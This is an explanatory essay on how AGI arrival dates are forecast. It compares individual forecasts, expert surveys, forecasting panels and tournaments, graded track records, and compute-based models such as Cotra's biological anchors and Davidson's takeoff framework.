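Even a perfect probability distribution over dates assumes that AGI will have a clear arrival date, which Ord doubts. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers far below can see the cloud and sensibly prepare for it, for example by roping themselves together. When they reach it, they find a faint haze that slowly thickens, and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. Later they all agree that they have come out above it. Both concepts are useful from a distance, but the concept of AGI becomes less useful as people get close to it.

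AI systems may already be close to AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even a named test might not have settled the question. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well an AI works out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Whether a forecast of a 90% score by 2027 came true would therefore have depended on the software around the model.

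Ord proposes forecasting the point at which AI changes civilisation, because that is the deadline for most plans. His examples include AI that could take over the world and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. One reader objected that these might happen at very different times and are as vague as AGI. Ord accepted this, but replied that exact definitions have their own problem. A forecast of when 99% of remote jobs will be automated depends heavily on how hard the last few are to automate, and some of those may stay with people for legal or personal reasons unrelated to how powerful AI is.

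This seems to be a trade-off. Ord's loose milestone is enough for someone deciding when a safety plan must be ready, but two people betting against each other need an exact one.

### Reasons to name a year anyway

AI 2027 uses dates for a good reason, which is that a story in which one event leads to another has to place each event in time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the AI systems in the story a specific set of goals that they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being exactly right. The year was a similar choice. One co-author has since explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started, and that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028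 would have been a lot of work.

Dates also let people check and correct a forecast before its deadline, which they couldn't do with a vague claim that AI will soon be very powerful. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

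Greenblatt also wanted intermediate predictions from Anthropic. The company had published few, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and calculated that AI would need to be making the company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026. The evidence was mixed. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees put the speed-up for coding at about a factor of four, while Kokotajlo's estimate for August was a factor of two. Early predictions can therefore test a forecast only if people agree on how to measure the result.

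It can also be reasonable to warn people about a danger that will probably not arrive so soon. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as normal because an eruption is unlikely. By the same reasoning, a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years is important news, and a vivid story may convey it better than a graph.

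Ord expects some people to dismiss AI 2027, and perhaps everyone with similar concerns, if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Some readers wished the scenario had used 2029 or 2030 for this reason. The co-author who explained the choice of year thinks any date between about the 15th and 85th percentile is acceptable as long as the authors are open about where it falls. That rule is sensible, and AI 2027 probably met the percentile condition, but it could have made the date's position much harder to miss by printing the authors' medians beside the title. The reasons for choosing a scenario's year do not justify quoting that year as a forecast.

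### A year with a probability

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives more informative forecasts. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI” by 2028*. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expected it to take another three to six years.

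Legg's forecast gives a 65% probability that minimal AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, he will not have been clearly wrong, since he allowed a 35% chance of that, but people can judge him fairly over many such forecasts. Giving a probability also shows that he changed his mind, which nobody would have known if he had just said "2028" both times. He had earlier said 50% for roughly the same deadline. The probability should fall as the deadline approaches unless there are signs of progress, so the rise to 65% means that the past year impressed him considerably.

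Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI within two to three years. The range is some help, but it could be a 50% interval or a 90% one. The two founders' dates are both around 2028 but refer to different milestones. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI, and Legg's earlier timetable would put that in the early 2030s.

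Legg's 65% is still only one point on a distribution. It doesn't show whether he would give 70% or 95% by 2035, or whether he assumes companies will keep developing AI at full speed.

That assumption matters a great deal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which gives earlier dates than the one in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put another bare year in the subtitle of *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After ...", but they qualify it in the text. All of them think that a *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They also call for a pause or a large slowdown, which would make their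 own condition false. If they succeed and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be very hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

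## How do surveys and forecasting panels arrive at a date, and how well have they done?

A survey or panel combines the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people into one date, whereas forecasters like Legg, Kokotajlo and Lifland give only their own. The combined date looks more authoritative, but it depends heavily on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and what they do with the answers.

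### From individual answers to one date

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, which they describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They arrived at a date in five steps:

1. *Choose the respondents.* They contacted people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% took part, or 2,778 researchers.
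2. *Word the event.* The main question was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. *Ask for numbers.* Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
4. *Fit a curve to each person's answers.* The team used a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. It supplies a probability for every year, including those the person never mentioned.
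5. *Combine the curves.* For each year, the team averaged everyone's probabilities. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

For HLMI, that year was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the team's 2022 survey. The average reached 10% in 2027.

The seemingly arbitrary choice of a gamma curve in the fourth step makes little difference. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that a gamma curve sometimes misses one of a person's three points badly. For example, it turned one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed with curves that pass through all three points.

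The fifth step matters more. Averaging people's dates would not work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median respondent thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years, but the mean answer was 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, though it can still misrepresent what most people think. If three experts put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%, the mean is 35%, although two of them think it very unlikely. The median is 10%, which ignores how confident the first expert is. Adamczewski chose the median, but he has very little confidence that it is better.

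The choice of respondents can matter even more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. By 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Most staff also expected AI to be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, but they also have unusual jobs and a stake in the company's success.

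Grace's respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That low share makes it less likely that enthusiasts or alarmists dominated the survey, but it also suggests that many answers were quick guesses.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about the *full automation of labour*, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every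 occupation, or nearly every one. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other question came after several about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Respondents may also think that an occupation is more than a list of tasks, but that would hardly explain so large a gap.

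The shape of the curves exaggerates the gap. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart, and Adamczewski calculates that the 20% dates are 20 years apart. For years such as 2100, estimates of the probability of full automation of labour cluster near 0% and near 100%. The average therefore rises very slowly, and a small change in opinion can move the 50% date by decades.

Asking for probabilities instead of years also makes a large difference. The table gives the median answers to each version, before any curve-fitting.

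| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who named years typically saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities typically put the chance within 20 years at 30%. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% point 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. One possible reason for the difference is that sceptics can answer "0%" when asked for a probability, but have to name a year when asked for a date.

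Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation of labour as two wordings of one question. When he pooled the answers, he found a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He wanted to stop people from picking whichever date they preferred, and had some evidence that they do. Of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the date for HLMI, and none gave only the later date, for full automation. Pooling prevents this, but 2073 could give the false impression that researchers have a settled opinion between the two dates.

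The answers to another of Grace's questions give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the typical area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI date than to the date for full automation of labour.

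Survey dates can stay stable even when some respondents change their minds. The date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and researchers first contacted in 2019 gave 2060. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. In the early surveys, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts.

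In wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about its strict version of AGI, a system that beats leading professionals in every desk job at no more than five times the cost. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

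These years are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying the conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

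The forecast is also for when the panel will agree that a system qualifies as AGI, rather than when such a system is first built. The institute therefore doesn't have to test a system in every desk job, but the panel might take years to agree.

The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would match a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be greater. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will at least match agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 20% chance that the panel will have agreed by 2039 that AGI exists. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so they are not fully comparable, but they suggest that some experts think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

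An earlier question on the panel shows how wording can go wrong. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that this is a lot of progress for the slowest option and might lead people to expect more than they otherwise would. One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

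The critic's stronger complaint was about a question that asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert said 23% would choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two figures can differ widely, since a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording in its first report on the panel. The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

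### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and can update their answers at any time. Each question has exact resolution criteria, the written test for whether a forecast was right. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the medians for the site's two well-known AGI questions in October 2022, which differed by 12 years depending on what counted as AGI. The median was 2028 for the weaker version and 2040 for the stronger one.

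Hadshar's main subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its criteria for "advanced AI" were stricter than Metaculus's weaker version and looser than its stronger one. A single system had to:

- reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it apart from a person;
- answer questions well across many fields;
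- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Criteria like these let people settle a forecast without arguing about what intelligence is. But they have the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor saw in all definitions based on test performance. A system could also fail just because it was slow to learn an Atari game. A Metaculus date is therefore a forecast of when AI will pass certain tests rather than when it will change the economy.

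Grace and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues add that dates have become much earlier even for versions that require robotics.

The tournament's forecasters had more reason to think carefully than most survey respondents, because they worked in teams for four months, wrote down their reasoning and could earn rewards for accuracy. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and experts gave 2046. But their answers depended on the wording of the question. Superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI that could completely replace human labour or have an equally profound effect.

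The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI, defined in the survey as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, by 2070. They thought this was less likely than AGI, while the expert panel thought an impact on the scale of agriculture was more likely than AGI. The difference probably comes from the definitions, since AI could transform society without producing 15% growth. The superforecasters' growth forecasts were also inconsistent. They gave only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, but the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

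### Abilities that arrived early

The long-range dates are all still in the future, but many of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four questions about AI's abilities, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

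Newer forecasts have also predicted slower progress than occurred. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and member of the expert panel, scored a range of them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The table includes some of Todd's examples and the panel's forecast for METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a stated success rate (here 80%).

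| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Median expert on the panel in spring 2026: time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
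| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the survey began on 20 April, the longest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to slightly more than double in eight months, but it doubled before the survey closed.

The forecast about mathematics was wrong by almost three decades. Researchers also seem to have misjudged which abilities would come first. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems.

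Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect scores to rise by a constant number of points, when steady progress can double them each time. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he would expect a later step from 10% to 12% rather than from 10% to 20%. This makes a forecaster much too cautious just before a score starts rising quickly.

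Ajeya Cotra tested her forecasting on a more varied set of tasks. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one that she gave about a 20% chance. She published the scores in Planned Obsolescence in August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
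| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent story game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

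Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had already done about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, but progress in organising was only roughly on schedule. AI still can't plan a wedding, which is also one of the tasks that Narayanan said would change his mind, if AI could do them, about how much AI has to learn in the real world.

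### Forecasts that were too fast

The forecasts that overestimated AI are mostly about its effect on people's work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had graded by September, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

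This is a very small sample, and the website chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Some of the grades are also debatable. AI had written about 90% of the code for Anthropic's own programming tool, which is far less than 90% of all code, and people could argue over when an agent has "joined the workforce". The prediction about radiologists is the clearest failure and perhaps the most useful. AI became good at reading scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job.

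In 2023, AI researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, although they gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for when machines could replace AI researchers. They also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys.

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly people would start using AI, while its most confident promoters have overestimated how quickly it would replace workers. According to Todd, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected, though Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect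 on GDP or employment.

### From test scores to the economy

This record gives some reason to move every date closer, but less than the long list of surprises suggests. If forecasters thought AI would take until 2030 to master FrontierMath and it took until 2026, they may also have underestimated what AI's abilities will do, so economic transformation could come much sooner than they think.

These surprises are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. Scores in mathematics, in programming and on METR's tasks all rose quickly because the same models improved, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have underestimated the scores on every test.

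The tests also favour AI. Cotra chose tasks that are easy to specify, and notes that this makes them easier for AI. A computer can check a proof, but most work is more like planning a birthday party, where guests reply late and suppliers run out of stock. A test score that rises faster than forecasters expected therefore doesn't show that the rest of a job has become easier for AI at the same pace.

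The participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast the spread of green technology, and they were too optimistic. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured less than a thirtieth of what even the superforecasters had predicted. These technologies needed factories, investors and customers, as AI does when it moves from a test into the economy. Two cases from another industry can't prove much, but they show that people can underestimate an invention's abilities and still overestimate how fast a technology will spread.

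Correct forecasts about the economy deserve some scepticism too. GDP and employment usually change slowly, so anyone who predicts "about the same as last year" will usually be right, whether or not they understand AI. In the tournament, individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that continued the existing trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend formula. People who correctly predicted little economic change in 2025 may therefore have no special insight into what will happen by 2035.

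The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. That result concerns risks, not dates for AGI, but it gives little reason to hope that asking the forecasters who best predicted last year's benchmark results would produce the right date.

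## How is a timeline calculated from computing power or from past failures?

Surveys and panels ask people for a date but don't specify how to reach it. A forecaster can instead list the quantities the date depends on, estimate each one and calculate the result. Readers can then see which estimates produced the date and change any they disagree with. Two models from Open Philanthropy are the best-known early examples. Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020, starts from the computing power needed to train AI. Tom Davidson's, from 2021, starts from the number of years researchers have spent trying to build AGI without success.

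Forecasts based on computing power are much older than Cotra's report. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces them to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared how many operations per second computers and the human brain perform. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same method to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

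### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a *transformative model*, meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
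3. Estimate how much computation a developer could buy in each future year, given its budget and the price of chips.
4. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could meet by then.

Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) to train.

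The first step is the hardest, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. She counted this in several ways, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
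|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, which gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
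| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | – | 10% |

The *horizon* is the amount of work a model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. One learning to run a company might have to work for months first, so each round of feedback would take far more computation. Cotra named the length of the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

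Adding the weights from the top of the table gives 30% before the medium-horizon anchor and 60% after it, so the median requirement falls in the medium-horizon range. The strange-looking anchors at either end have little effect on it. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates.

For the second and third steps, Cotra extended existing trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of about a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.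 The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

She thought this distribution overstated the chance of transformative AI by an early date, because regulation or some other obstacle might intervene, and understated the chance by a late date, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method, but finds it useful for setting limits on the date. If simply training an enormous network would work by the 2050s, researchers looking for something cheaper could well succeed sooner.

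In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, with a 60% chance by 2050. She had become more confident that larger versions of existing systems would keep improving. Her report had imagined a model that could automate science in general, but she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science.

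### How much the requirement matters

Suppose a transformative model needs 1,000 times more computation than a forecaster expected, perhaps because the horizon is 1,000 times longer. The resulting delay depends on the growth of *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

*delay in years = log(1,000) / log(g)*

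The table shows this delay for four growth rates. It also shows when effective compute, starting from GPT-3's level, would reach the medium-horizon anchor if growth stayed constant.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the need is 1,000 times greater | Medium-horizon anchor reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 5.9 years | 2043 |
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 years | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 years | 2031 |
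| 24-fold | 2.2 years | 2028 |

If computing power grows 24-fold a year, misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 changes the date by about two years, while misjudging the growth rate changes it by more than a decade. Growth this fast cannot last, because developers will eventually run short of money, chips or electricity. If it slowed to 1.3-fold a year before AI became transformative, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years. Forecasts based on computing power can therefore have an early median and still give a substantial chance of a very late date.

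Cotra's largest error was in the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, reports that her assumptions and those of Davidson's later model implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. The difference came mostly from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra assumed.

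Cotra based her figure mainly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow test but can't do this for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

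Some early critics had noticed the problem. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two guesses. He mainly questioned the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he mentioned algorithms too. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for important trends instead of ranges. This made the distribution too narrow, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

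Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought the method was unsound because a new kind of AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. No new kind of AI has done that yet. He also argued that AGI would come before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would replace them. As of 2026, existing methods do seem to be succeeding quickly. On the whole, the retrospective supports Cotra's method more than her date. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

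### Newer evidence on computation and algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress have continued to rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year, twice the rate used to calculate the 10.7-fold figure. Multiplied by a fourfold yearly increase in computation, this would give the 24-fold growth in the table.

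But the computation figures may be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models typically have been. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he knows the real figures. He reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some of the most capable in the world. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, a pseudonymous user adds that Anthropic has said this includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

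If outsiders overestimated how much computation a model took, they probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms were. Suppose they believed that it took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 10²⁶. Its abilities are the same either way, so its algorithms must be four times more efficient than they thought. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to algorithms. In 2020, the evidence seemed to show that computation mattered more. Epoch AI's summary justified Cotra's focus on computation partly by noting that training computation had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had improved only 44-fold since 2012.

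This makes timelines harder to calculate, because outsiders can't see next year's ideas the way they can count data centres and see new ones under construction. Kaplan's figures also cover only one company. Computation still matters for finding better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

We can roughly estimate how much algorithms matter by taking a model that Anthropic trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP and calculating how much computation the same training would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

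| Yearly improvement in algorithms, 2020–2026 | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ |

With the lowest rate, AI is still well short of every anchor. With the highest, it has passed the lifetime anchor and is within a factor of about 20 of the short-horizon anchor. The lifetime anchor now looks too low, because no transformative AI has appeared. The highest estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest, but it is still thousands of times below the medium-horizon anchor in the middle of Cotra's range.

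There may be no single correct rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times more efficient at 10²⁵. Some of the measured algorithmic progress would then depend on larger training runs, and progress would slow if the runs stopped growing.

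*Pretraining loss* offers a partial check on all these estimates. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects both better algorithms and more computation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in the figures that OpenAI published in November. This is good evidence that effective compute has recently grown faster than before, at least at OpenAI. However, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Progress in that stage would add to whatever the loss figures show.

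### When AI helps to develop AI

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve at the same rate whether AI is useless or nearly able to do everything. Davidson changed this in a 2023 model that he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. It defines AGI as AI that could "readily" do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which means that a firm could profitably automate any such task with less than a year of preparation. The model adds a feedback loop to Cotra's calculation:

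1. As effective compute grows, AI becomes able to do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
2. This attracts investment in chips and algorithms, and AI takes over some of the research itself.
3. The research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster.
4. AI can then do a still larger share of tasks, and the cycle repeats until it can do all of them.

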